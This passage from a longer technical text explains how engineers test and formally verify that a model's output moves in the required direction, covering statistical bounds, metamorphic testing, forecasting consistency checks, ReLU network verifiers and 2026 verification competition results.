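Direction requirements mostly avoid this difficulty, because we can compare two credit applications that differ only in missed payments without defining what makes an applicant risky.

### Proposals for statistical certification

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the failure rates aviation requires. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for critical functions such as flight control. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

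Levy and Perl point out that no major AI regulation gives a figure for acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability and a range of inputs, and that developers then show by sampling that their system stays below the maximum. Separating the two steps seems sensible, because the developer's engineers shouldn't decide how many misses society accepts.

The sampling method is less convincing for missed detections. RoMA makes many random changes to one input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often a score would exceed a set limit. This can produce a very low estimate of failure probability from a modest number of samples, but the estimate is reliable only if the extreme scores follow the fitted curve. Levy and Perl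 acknowledge that the assumption of normality does not always hold. In a comparison on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about failures as rare as one in a million, which depend on the far end of the curve.

A second tool, gRoMA, averages these estimates over many inputs of one category and limits the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages. The bound is loose for rare events. Keeping the error below one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 trillion inputs, compared with 3 million clean trials under the zero-failure bound. gRoMA also examines only inputs that the network already classifies correctly. It would not count a pedestrian whom the detector misses in the original picture, so developers would have to measure such misses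 separately.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the testing needed by using earlier evidence. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before the final test, that the miss rate is at most one in 10 million. In the worst case, the other 10% of their belief is on a rate just above the limit of one in a million, since such a detector is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' rule then gives 95% confidence in the limit after about 830,000 clean trials instead of 3 million. The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues would base it on evidence from development, including proofs of robustness, though they say such proofs can't justify a claim about the whole system by themselves.

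Another option is to combine several detectors. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) covers obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. The researchers group pictures by how the network processes them internally and sample from the groups, so that testing is less likely to miss a group the network handles badly. Their design has three subsystems with two channels each, and the train goes into a safe state unless all three subsystems agree. They calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone.

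The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million, and engineers could support each detector's figure with 3,000 clean trials. But if thick fog hides one person in 10,000 from both detectors, the pair misses at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated rate. A test with 3,000 people would have a 74% chance of including nobody whom the fog hides. Combining a camera with radar should make shared misses rarer, but engineers would still need 3 million clean trials of the two together to show by testing alone that shared misses occur less than once in a million.

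## Testing whether outputs move in the expected direction

Engineers can test whether an output moves in the expected direction without any labels, whereas measuring how often a detector misses pedestrians requires pictures that people have labelled. For example, the credit model's estimated risk must never fall as the number of missed payments rises. A tester scores an application with two missed payments, changes the two to a three, and scores it again. If the estimate drops from 12% to 9%, the model has broken the requirement, whatever the applicant's true risk of default.

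This is a case of metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output is unknown or impractical to work out. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the tester derives a follow-up input from a source input and checks whether the outputs satisfy a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the outputs must compare. For a direction requirement, that rule is the inequality with the sign s and the tolerance τ.

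A failed test proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which one. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the forecasts can't both be right. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it less accurate.

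### Adding an insult to a complaint

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted metamorphic testing to language software. Their method, CheckList, includes directional expectation tests, in which the tester edits a text in a way that should push the output in a known direction. They tried these on five programs that score how positive a text is. They added a phrase such as "You are lame." to tweets addressed to airlines and counted a failure if the score rose by more than 0.1. They also added compliments and counted a drop of more than 0.1 as a failure.

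| Program | Failures after an insult | Failures after a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 34.6% | 12.4% |
| RoBERTa | 13.2% | 10.2% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.8% | 12.6% |
| BERT | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These results date from 2019 and 2020, so they don't describe current products. Microsoft's program handled insults well but compliments badly, which shows why testers should try changes in both directions.

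BERT, a research model trained on film reviews, almost never failed the two direction tests, but it misjudged 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A program could pass both tests just by counting positive and negative words, which doesn't help with a sentence like this one.

### Choosing the pairs

The tester first chooses base points, which are the inputs to be changed. Real applications show how a credit model treats the people who apply, but they don't include every valid input the requirement covers. It makes sense to draw some base points from the application records and others from the whole valid range, and to report results for the two sets separately.

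Whether a test finds a wrong-direction output depends on how far apart the two inputs in each pair are. The network g in the first section rises to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0.5 at x = 1.5, and rises again to 2 at x = 2. If the inputs are always exactly 1 apart, no pair will reveal the dip, because g(x + 1) is never lower than g(x). The closest case is x = 0.5, where both outputs are 0.5. Comparing x = 1 with x = 1.5 reveals the full fall from 1 to 0.5. Very small steps can also miss the dip, because each fall may be within the test's tolerance. Testers therefore need to use several step sizes.

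The changed input also has to make sense. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) lists the expected direction for each input of a credit scorecard, including monthly income and the debt ratio, which is monthly debt payments and living costs divided by income. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 and spends $2,000 on these, a ratio of 0.5. If the tester raises the income to $6,000 and leaves the ratio alone, the new record describes someone who spends $3,000. To keep spending at $2,000, the tester should also lower the ratio to 0.33. Both changes should reduce the risk, so the expected direction is still clear. In this scorecard, the rule that more open loans mean more risk doesn't apply to applicants with none, so the tester should exclude pairs that start at zero loans.

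Tests need a tolerance when the same input can produce different outputs, as often happens with language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) notes that a forecaster which gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not completely flawed. Testers can repeat some inputs unchanged, measure how much the output varies, and set the tolerance above that variation.

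Finally, the report should include how often the output moves in the wrong direction and by how much. Suppose one credit model wrongly lowers the estimated risk in 500 of 10,000 pairs, by 0.1 percentage points each time. Another does so in five pairs, but by 30 points. The second model fails less often, but its failures could turn a rejection into an approval.

### When income rises with age

Changing one input can mislead when that input normally moves with others. Here is an invented model, with income in thousands of dollars:

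risk (%) = 40 + 0.1 × income − 0.8 × age

A 25-year-old who earns $30,000 gets an estimated risk of 23%. Raising only the income to $60,000 moves the estimate in the wrong direction, to 26%. But suppose people who earn $60,000 in the lender's records are typically 45 and get an estimate of 10%. The one-input test alone could lead a reader to conclude that the model rates high earners as riskier, although most high earners get far lower estimates than most low earners. A chart of average risk by income would slope downwards and hide the fault.

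This model breaks the income requirement set earlier, which holds all other inputs equal, because it gives the better paid of two otherwise identical 25-year-olds the higher estimate. If hardly any 25-year-olds in the data earn $60,000, the model had few examples to learn from, and the failure affects few people. Testers can limit the changes to incomes found among applicants of the same age, and run a second test in which age and income rise together.

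Sometimes the changed input is a proxy for something that isn't among the model's inputs. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) points out that exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment, which can legitimately lower the probability of repayment. If the predicted probability falls as income rises at that level, the requirement may need to cover a narrower range of incomes.

Changing one input at a time can also miss failures. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained a network on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, with four inputs that should each move the output in a set direction. For one person's record, charts of the four inputs looked correct when each varied alone. The output still went the wrong way when several changed together. A small function shows how this can happen:

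h(x, y) = x + y − 3xy

The output is 0 when x = 0 and y = 0. Raising either input alone to 1 raises the output to 1, but raising both lowers it to −1. A test that changes one input at a time could have found this fault by starting from x = 1 and y = 0 and raising y, but testers who try only a few starting points may never try that one.

### Searching for a violation

Random pairs are easy to generate but can miss rare failures. If one pair in 10,000 breaks the rule, the chance that 3,000 random pairs show no violation is

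(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

So the test would miss the fault about 74% of the time. It takes about 30,000 pairs to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. Running that many takes little time and money for a small credit model, but a lot for a language model that searches the web before each answer.

Testers who can see the weights can use gradients to guide the search. The search program starts from a pair of inputs and shifts both, a little at a time, to increase the drop in output from the lower input to the higher one. For example, the first section's network f rises to 3 at x = 3 and falls back to 0 at x = 6. The pair 2 and 3.5 passes, because f(2) = 2 and f(3.5) = 2.5. From there, the search moves the lower input up to 3 and the higher one up to 6, and finds a drop from 3 to 0. But from the pair 1 and 2, it moves the inputs towards each other until they meet, and finds no drop. A gradient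 search therefore has to start from many pairs.

A genetic algorithm does a similar job using only the outputs, by keeping the worst cases found so far and varying them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried one on a chess program that scores positions from −1 to 1. The score should stay the same when testers rotate or mirror certain boards. Random sampling found differences above 0.05 on 15.0% of boards, compared with 8.9% for the genetic algorithm. But the genetic algorithm found differences above 0.75 more often, on 0.09% of boards compared with 0.01%. These tests check whether the score stays the same rather than whether it moves in the expected direction, but the search problem is much the same.

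Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, also published as *Higher Income, Larger Loan?*, designed a search that works on any model without access to its weights:

1. Run the model on random inputs and train a decision tree, a set of nested if–then rules, to imitate its outputs.
2. Translate the tree into a logical formula, and have a solver find a pair of inputs for which the tree breaks the requirement.
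3. Generate more such pairs by varying the values and by forcing the solver into other branches of the tree.
4. Run the real model on these pairs. If none of them breaks the requirement there, add the model's outputs to the training data, retrain the tree and repeat.

In one example, a decision tree grants a high loan to someone with an income of 30 and a contract length of 9, but only a medium loan if the length is 10. The solver finds this pair of inputs directly from the rules, whereas random sampling would have to pick inputs on both sides of the boundary by chance.

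Sharma and Wehrheim tested 90 models, trained with nine learning methods on ten datasets, using up to about 1,000 pairs per model. Their tree method found violations in 68 models. Adaptive random testing, which picks pairs far from those already tried, found them in 58, and a standard random testing tool found them in 42. Among the ten neural networks, the three methods found violations in eight, six and four. Ten other models were trained with LightGBM, using settings meant to guarantee the direction. The tree method found violations in two of these, and the other methods found none.

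Every reported violation is real, because the last step runs the actual model. But the tree can be a poor imitation of the model. The random methods found violations in nine models where the tree method found none. All nine came from two datasets on which the models were inaccurate, and the tree seems to have generalised differently from the models.

### What a clean test supports

If 3,000 random pairs show no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000, by the zero-failure bound in the previous section and under the same conditions. A gradient or tree search that finds no violation doesn't give a bound on the rate, because it doesn't draw pairs at random. It may still be better evidence than random testing if the same search has found faults in similar models. Ruling out every violation requires a proof, which the next section covers.

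A model can pass every direction test and still be inaccurate. A credit model that gives every applicant a 10% risk passes them all, because its output never moves in the wrong direction. Testers should also check that the output changes when it should, and measure accuracy separately.

### Forecasts by language models

Direction tests suit forecasts because they don't require the right answers, which nobody knows yet. Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about quantities that can move only one way, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, repeated each query several times and took the median. They scored how far the order of the five forecasts departed from the order of the years, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete reversal. GPT-3.5-turbo scored above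 0.2 on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%.

This cut-off is lenient. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives a score of only 0.05, and swapping the first and third gives exactly 0.2, so neither counts. The share of questions with any reversal was probably higher. The score also doesn't measure how large a reversal is, so a forecast out of order by one climber counts as much as one out of order by a thousand.

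Paleka and colleagues used pairs of events in which the first implies the second, so the first can't be more probable. They counted a violation as a failure if it was roughly as bad as, or worse than, giving 50% and 60% to two events of which exactly one must happen. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed on 27% of the pairs based on prediction-market questions and 18% of those based on news articles. Forecasters with worse violations tended to be less accurate, but the correlation was only 0.51 for the prediction-market pairs and 0.21 for the news pairs. Adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent on other checks didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

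Results since then depend partly on how testers ask the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on chains of linked outcomes, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. The outcomes in each chain belonged to a single event, so the models may have seen them side by side, which makes contradictions easier to avoid.

Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write chains of nested questions around 1,587 forecasting questions, then put each question separately to GPT-5.1 with web search. The forecasts moved the wrong way by an average of 1.9 percentage points per step, counting correct steps as zero. That average could come from many small reversals or a few large ones. They then trained a smaller model to revise the related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind each one. This cut the average wrong-way movement by about 82% and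 made the forecasts more accurate, lowering the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the accuracy gain was only 2.7%.

A badly written chain can produce a false violation. Another language model screened the chains, and the researchers checked 50 of the approved ones by hand and found no errors. By the zero-failure bound, up to 5.8% of the approved chains could still be wrong.

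### Sicker patients, riskier loans and worse answers

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) took 1,001 admission notes from intensive care and changed one vital sign at a time, for example raising a heart rate from 89 to 120. Eight language models estimated each patient's risk of death before and after the change. On average, the estimate moved in the expected direction in 67.1% of cases. This rose to 87.9% when the researchers replaced each note with a short template containing only the vital signs and basic details such as age. They suggest that the other information in a full note dilutes the effect of one number.

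Most of these failures did not show up in the averages. For Phi4-14B, the average change in estimated risk followed the severity of the vital sign in every comparison, but the direction was correct in only 73.1% of individual cases. The figure for individual cases matters more because a doctor uses the estimate for one patient.

The test itself may cause some of the failures. It counts an unchanged estimate as wrong, though a requirement that only forbids reversals would allow it. It also draws values evenly within each range, so a very low heart rate is as likely to be 5 beats per minute as 40. Its severity scale rates a systolic blood pressure of 130 as worse than one of 95, which is doubtful in intensive care.

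In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's history and the model's previous estimate fixed, and added evidence that breathing had become slightly, moderately or much worse, or had improved by similar amounts. Across 4,545 cases, the estimate rose 97.3% to 99.9% of the time after evidence of worsening, depending on the strength of the evidence, but fell only 86.8% to 91.9% of the time after evidence of improvement. Evidence of strong worsening raised the estimate by 45 points on average, while evidence of strong improvement lowered it by 26. Neutral evidence did not change the estimate, so the model was not just reacting to extra text.

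The model was still a poor predictor. On the unaltered records, it ranked a random case that led to a ventilator above one that did not in only 54.5% of comparisons, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers had matched the two groups by age, sex and care unit, which makes them harder to tell apart, but the estimates were too inaccurate for any hospital to rely on.

A model's decisions can change in the wrong direction, as well as its scores. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using each suspect's original record and ten altered versions with more or less serious crimes. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Each suspect had several altered records that could reveal such a reversal, so the failure rate per pair of records was probably below 5%.

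*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two rules for a model that predicts how past loans would have turned out at other interest rates. A written-off loan must still fail at a higher rate, and a loan repaid in full must still succeed at a lower one. Nobody can observe these alternative outcomes, so such rules are among the few checks available. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies a looser check to mortgage decisions, which is that average approval rates should rise with credit score. As with Phi4-14B, a correct average can hide reversals for individual applicants.

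Language models that judge other models' answers should give better answers higher scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) treated the answer GPT-4 preferred as the better one. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave that answer a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. Ties count as failures, so these figures mostly show how poorly the judges separate answers, not how often they rank them in the wrong order. When the judges rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most common one, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence of a reversal.

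*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool that generates an answer for each level of a scoring guide, so that testers can see whether a judge's scores follow the order of the levels. A second language model confirms the level of each generated answer. If this model and the judge both overrate long answers, the model may confirm too high a level for a padded answer, and the judge will then seem to have scored it correctly.

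## Proving that an output never moves the wrong way

A credit model that passes 30,000 random direction tests can still lower an applicant's estimated risk because the applicant missed a payment, for some combination of inputs that nobody tested. To rule this out, engineers run a verifier on the network's weights. The verifier proves that a missed payment never lowers the estimate, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

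### Two copies of the same network

Verifiers usually answer questions about one input at a time, such as whether the output can fall below 0 anywhere in a given range. A direction requirement concerns two inputs, so engineers give the verifier two copies of the network with the same weights. The first copy receives x. The second receives x′, which has the same values except that input i may be higher. The verifier then looks for a valid pair with

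s · (f(x′) − f(x)) < −τ

A proof that no such pair exists shows that the network meets the requirement. Wurm (2025) points out in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that two copies of a network running side by side are a larger network of the same kind. A tool that handles linear conditions on the inputs and outputs can therefore check the requirement without a new method.

The yearly verification competition specifies requirements in a format called VNN-LIB. According to Ladner and colleagues, its first version could not express a property that applies the same network twice, so engineers had to join the copies into one network themselves. Version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this restriction.

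### The same requirement as a slope

The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so we can also state the requirement in terms of their slopes. When the valid inputs form a box (a range for each input), the output never falls as input i rises if and only if every piece has a slope of at least 0 in that direction.

The first section's network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 3) has a slope of 1 between x = 0 and x = 3, and a slope of −1 above x = 3. A verifier therefore proves that the output never falls as x increases from 0 to 3. On the range from 0 to 5, it finds a counterexample, such as the inputs 3 and 5.

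The slope version needs only one copy of the network, and it also covers several inputs changing together. The function h in the previous section rose when either input went from 0 to 1 alone but fell when both went from 0 to 1 together. This can't happen if the slope in each input is at least 0 throughout the box, because raising both inputs has the same result as raising one and then the other.

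The slope version can be too strict for whole-number inputs. The first section's other network dips between 1 and 1.5, so it fails a slope check, but its output equals its input at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the input is a number of missed payments, the dip does no harm, and the two-copy version, restricted to whole-number inputs, would pass the network.

A bound on the slope also bounds the total fall. If the estimated risk never falls by more than 0.01 percentage points per missed payment, 24 missed payments can lower it by at most 0.24 points. Engineers can compare that figure with the tolerance.

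### How a verifier searches

If we knew which ReLU units were on, the network would be linear, and linear programming would quickly find the pair of inputs with the largest fall in output. But which units are on depends on the input.

An exact verifier gives each unit a switch d, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. Let z be the unit's weighted sum, L and U the lowest and highest values z can take, and y the output. Four conditions then describe the unit exactly:

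y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ U · d

y ≤ z − L · (1 − d)

When d = 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0, and when d = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear conditions where some variables must be whole numbers, then searches through the switch settings. Some verifiers instead use a logic solver, which records failed combinations so it can skip similar ones.

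For f on the range from 0 to 5, the first unit is always on, so each copy has one undecided switch. Since x′ is at least x, there are three cases:

- Both inputs are at most 3. The difference f(x′) − f(x) is x′ − x, which is never negative.
- Only x′ is above 3. The difference is 6 − x′ − x, which can be as low as −2.
- Both are above 3. The difference is x − x′, which gets close to −2.

The solver returns the pair 3 and 5. On the range from 0 to 3, only the first case remains, which proves that the output never moves the wrong way there.

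With 40 undecided switches there can be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, cases, so verifiers usually start with bounds that are quick to compute. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each unit separately. On the range from 0 to 5, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and ReLU(x − 3) is at most 2, so f is at least 0 − 2 × 2 = −4. This bound is correct but loose. f never goes below 0 on this range, but the bound combines the first unit's value at x = 0 with the second unit's value at x = 5.

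A better method bounds each unit between two straight lines. On this range ReLU(x − 3) is never above 0.4x, so f(x) is at least x − 0.8x = 0.2x, which is never negative. The bound is exact here, but it usually isn't in deep networks, because each nonlinear layer adds some error, and the error grows with the depth of the network and the size of the input range (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026, *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*).

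When a bound is too loose to decide the question, the verifier splits the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each. Take the network

k(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 3)

on the range from 0 to 5. Its slope is 1, then 3, then 1 again, so it always rises. A fast bound that treats the switches separately allows the third unit to be on while the second is off, which gives a slope of 1 − 2 = −1. The verifier can't conclude anything from this, so it splits the range at x = 3. Below 3 the third unit is off, and the slope is at least 1. Above 3 the second and third units are both on, and the slope is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Two quick calculations complete the proof.

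α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, mainly works this way, using linear bounds and repeatedly splitting the problem on a GPU. For smaller networks, it also uses an exact mixed-integer solver.

### Liu and colleagues' certified networks

Liu and colleagues used slope checks to decide when to stop training. Their basic check applies to a network with one layer of n ReLU units and a weighted sum of their outputs:

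f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ · x + bₙ)

If dⱼ is the switch of unit j and wⱼᵢ is its weight for input i, the slope in input i is

a₁w₁ᵢd₁ + … + aₙwₙᵢdₙ

A mixed-integer solver looks for the lowest value of this sum over every valid input point and every input variable that has a required direction. If the lowest value is at least 0, the network is monotone in all of those variables. The solver maintains a lower bound on the minimum that rises as it works, so it can stop once that bound reaches 0, even if it hasn't found the exact minimum.

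The check took less than four seconds with 100 units on a 48-core computer. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 switches.

At a corner, where a unit's sum is exactly 0, this encoding lets the solver treat the unit as either on or off. For f on the range from 0 to 3, the solver could treat the second unit as on at x = 3 and report a slope of −1, although the output never falls in that range. The check may therefore reject a network whose output never moves the wrong way, but it never accepts one whose output does.

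Deeper networks are much harder to check this way. The slope becomes a sum over every path from the input to the output, and each path counts only if all its units are on. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, each of which needs an extra variable. Liu and colleagues expected that solvers would not be able to solve a problem like this within an hour.

As a shortcut, Liu and colleagues split the network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If no block's outputs ever fall when its inputs rise, the whole network's output can't fall either. But a network can be monotone even if its blocks fail this check. For example, if the first block turns x into 5 − x and the second turns y into 5 − y, both blocks fail, but the network outputs 5 − (5 − x) = x, which rises with x. They therefore train every block to be monotone, so that the shortcut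 has a good chance of working. They reserve half of the units in every second layer for inputs with no required direction, and cut those units' connections to the inputs that do have one.

Blocks of a single layer would be even easier to check, because the verifier would only have to look at the signs of the weights. But a sign check would reject networks like k, which rises everywhere despite a negative weight. In four networks that passed the two-layer check, between 28% and 43% of the paths had a negative product of weights, so a sign check would have rejected all four.

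The full procedure is a loop:

1. Train the network to minimise its ordinary error plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the average squared size of any wrong-way slopes at 1,024 random points, which the program draws afresh at each training step.
2. Run the verifier on every block.
3. If every block passes, stop. Otherwise multiply λ by 10 and train again.

The penalty is computed only at sampled points, so the guarantee comes entirely from the second step. In its original form, the penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below 0, so Liu and colleagues modified it with a small constant. The loop is not guaranteed to end with an accurate network, because a large λ can make training fail.

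The certified networks remained accurate in tests. On COMPAS, they reached 68.8%, compared with 68.5% for the best alternative, a set of decision trees with direction constraints. On records of about half a million loans, they reached 65.2%, while networks of the same size with only non-negative weights reached 65.1% and needed no verifier. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the small difference on the loan data is no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

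The largest gain was on chest X-rays, where accuracy was 66.3%, against 65.4% for the best alternative. But Liu and colleagues had also retrained the part of the network that processes the images, which the other methods kept fixed. When they kept it fixed, their method's accuracy fell to 62.3%, below every alternative.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Wurm proved in 2025 that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a list of which units are on in each copy of the network, which linear programming can use to find a pair of inputs that breaks the requirement. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, including showing that a logic formula has no solution. A method that was fast on every network would therefore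 lead to fast methods for all of these problems, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives an explicit construction that turns a formula into a network. The formula is a list of m clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and a solution sets each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. The network's input z is a list with one entry for each variable, 1 for true and 0 for false.

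1. For each variable a, the network calculates 2(a − ½) and 2(½ − a) and limits both to between 0 and 1. The first result is 1 if a is true, and the second is 1 if a is false.
2. For each clause, it adds the results for the clause's terms and limits the sum to 1. A satisfied clause gives 1 and an unsatisfied one gives 0.
3. It adds up all the clauses and calculates g(z) = ReLU(sum − (m − 1)). This is 1 if every clause is satisfied and 0 if any is not.
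4. It takes one more input, t, between 0 and 1, and outputs ReLU(g(z) − t).

With the two clauses "a or b" and "not a or b", setting b to true satisfies both, so the sum is 2 and g(z) = 2 − 1 = 1. The output is then 1 − t, which falls from 1 to 0 as t rises. If we add the clauses "a or not b" and "not a or not b", every choice of a and b fails exactly one of the four clauses, so the sum is at most 3 and g(z) = 0. The output is then ReLU(−t), which stays at 0 for every t.

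Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable. If an input of 0.7 satisfies a clause, so does the rounded value 1, and an input of exactly 0.5 counts as neither true nor false. The output is therefore non-decreasing in t exactly when the formula has no solution. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs a network of only 1,203 units, but its variables can be set in about 10³⁰ ways.

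This worst-case result rules out, under the usual assumption, a method that is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy to check. We settled f, for example, by looking at three cases. There is also no reason to expect training to produce a network that encodes a difficult logic puzzle.

Verifiers can handle even some networks that encode puzzles. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, converted into networks by a similar construction. Four verifiers settled all 100 within a limit of roughly 100 seconds per formula. But random formulas of this size are fairly easy for modern logic solvers, so the result is little evidence about the hardest ones. Hard cases also don't depend on a few unusual weight settings. Wurm cites a proof by Soltanalian that adding random noise to every weight doesn't make exact verification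 fast on average, again under a standard assumption.

Checking monotonicity is in the same complexity class as checking that small input changes won't alter a classification, so engineers can use the same tools for both. Networks with smooth units such as sigmoids are harder to check because they aren't piecewise linear. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the slope of each smooth unit with a step function that bounds it. If the steps are too coarse, the verifier may fail to prove a true property, but any proof it finds is valid.

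### Estimating how long a bearing will last

The joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace applied these methods to a network that uses a series of sensor measurements from recent flights to estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground would use the estimate to decide when to replace a bearing. A natural direction requirement is that measurements indicating more wear must never lengthen the estimate, since that could lead staff to leave a badly worn bearing in place.

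*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins engineer, lists monotonicity among the properties that the project checked, along with stability and robustness against disturbed inputs. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the trial gave concrete evidence that formal methods can help meet several of the agency's certification objectives. But EASA concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger networks and more inputs.

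Cofer expected the first critical uses in aviation to involve small networks that take a few sensor inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum, rather than images. Direction requirements are easiest to state and prove for such networks. *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (2024) argues for formal monotonicity analysis in aviation.

A proof applies only to the weights that the verifier examined. Retraining the network invalidates it, and in an aircraft, so could radiation that flips a bit in the memory where the weights are stored. Allowing for such faults makes verification harder. Wurm shows that if the weights can vary even within small ranges, verification moves into a complexity class that is probably harder than co-NP. This is true even for networks without ReLU units, which are otherwise easy to verify.

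### Results from the 2026 competition

Collins turned the bearing network into a public benchmark with three versions, which have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights and other trained values. Two other benchmarks in the 2026 competition also include direction requirements. Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Verifiers that settled all |
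|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins remaining life | 62 | 45 | 17 | 7 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 0 | 50 | 4 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 0 | 1 |

Some of the Collins properties concern robustness, some concern monotonicity, and others require the estimate to stay within a set range. The competition scores them together, so we can't tell whether any of the 17 counterexamples shows an output moving the wrong way. But seven verifiers settled every property, which suggests that checks of this size are now routine.

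ACAS Xu advises pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each of its research networks has five inputs, 300 ReLU units and five outputs, and the lowest output determines the advice. The monotonic benchmark covers 31 of these networks, and all 50 of its properties turned out to be false. The organisers had not received a description of the benchmark when they published the results, so it is unclear which input was supposed to move which output.

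The counterexamples don't necessarily mean that the advice is wrong, because an output can move the wrong way without changing which of the five outputs is lowest. The benchmark shows that verifiers can find violations, but not whether they can prove monotonicity, because monotonicity didn't hold in any of its test cases.

NN4Sys is better evidence of that. It contains networks for computer systems, such as ones that estimate how many database rows match a query or choose the quality of a video stream. Some of its properties limit the prediction error, and others require a larger output for a larger input. α,β-CROWN proved all 194, and the next best verifier, Vibecheck, proved 184. The largest network in the benchmark has 37 million parameters, far more than the credit models and controllers for which engineers usually want such proofs.

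Verifiers have bugs, so it is worth running two with different designs. In the main part of the competition, the organisers penalised the fourth-placed verifier 94 times for wrong results or invalid counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN once. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no penalties, although its developers built it in two months mostly by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, and the organisers did so for each one. Checking a claimed proof is much harder, and the organisers hope to require proofs in a checkable form in future.

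Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers. An output that is constant in exact arithmetic could therefore fall by a billionth when the network runs. A small tolerance in the requirement avoids disputes over such cases.

### One record or the whole range

The monotonicity properties in the Collins benchmark are local. Each covers shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded series of measurements. Liu and colleagues describe another local check, which they call individual monotonicity. It tests whether lowering one or more of the inputs with a required direction could raise the output for one person's record. All other inputs stay fixed, which makes the search smaller.

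A lender could run such a check before rejecting an application, to make sure that the same applicant wouldn't have received a better estimate with a lower income or more missed payments. If the check fails, the lender has a counterexample to examine and can pass the case to a person.

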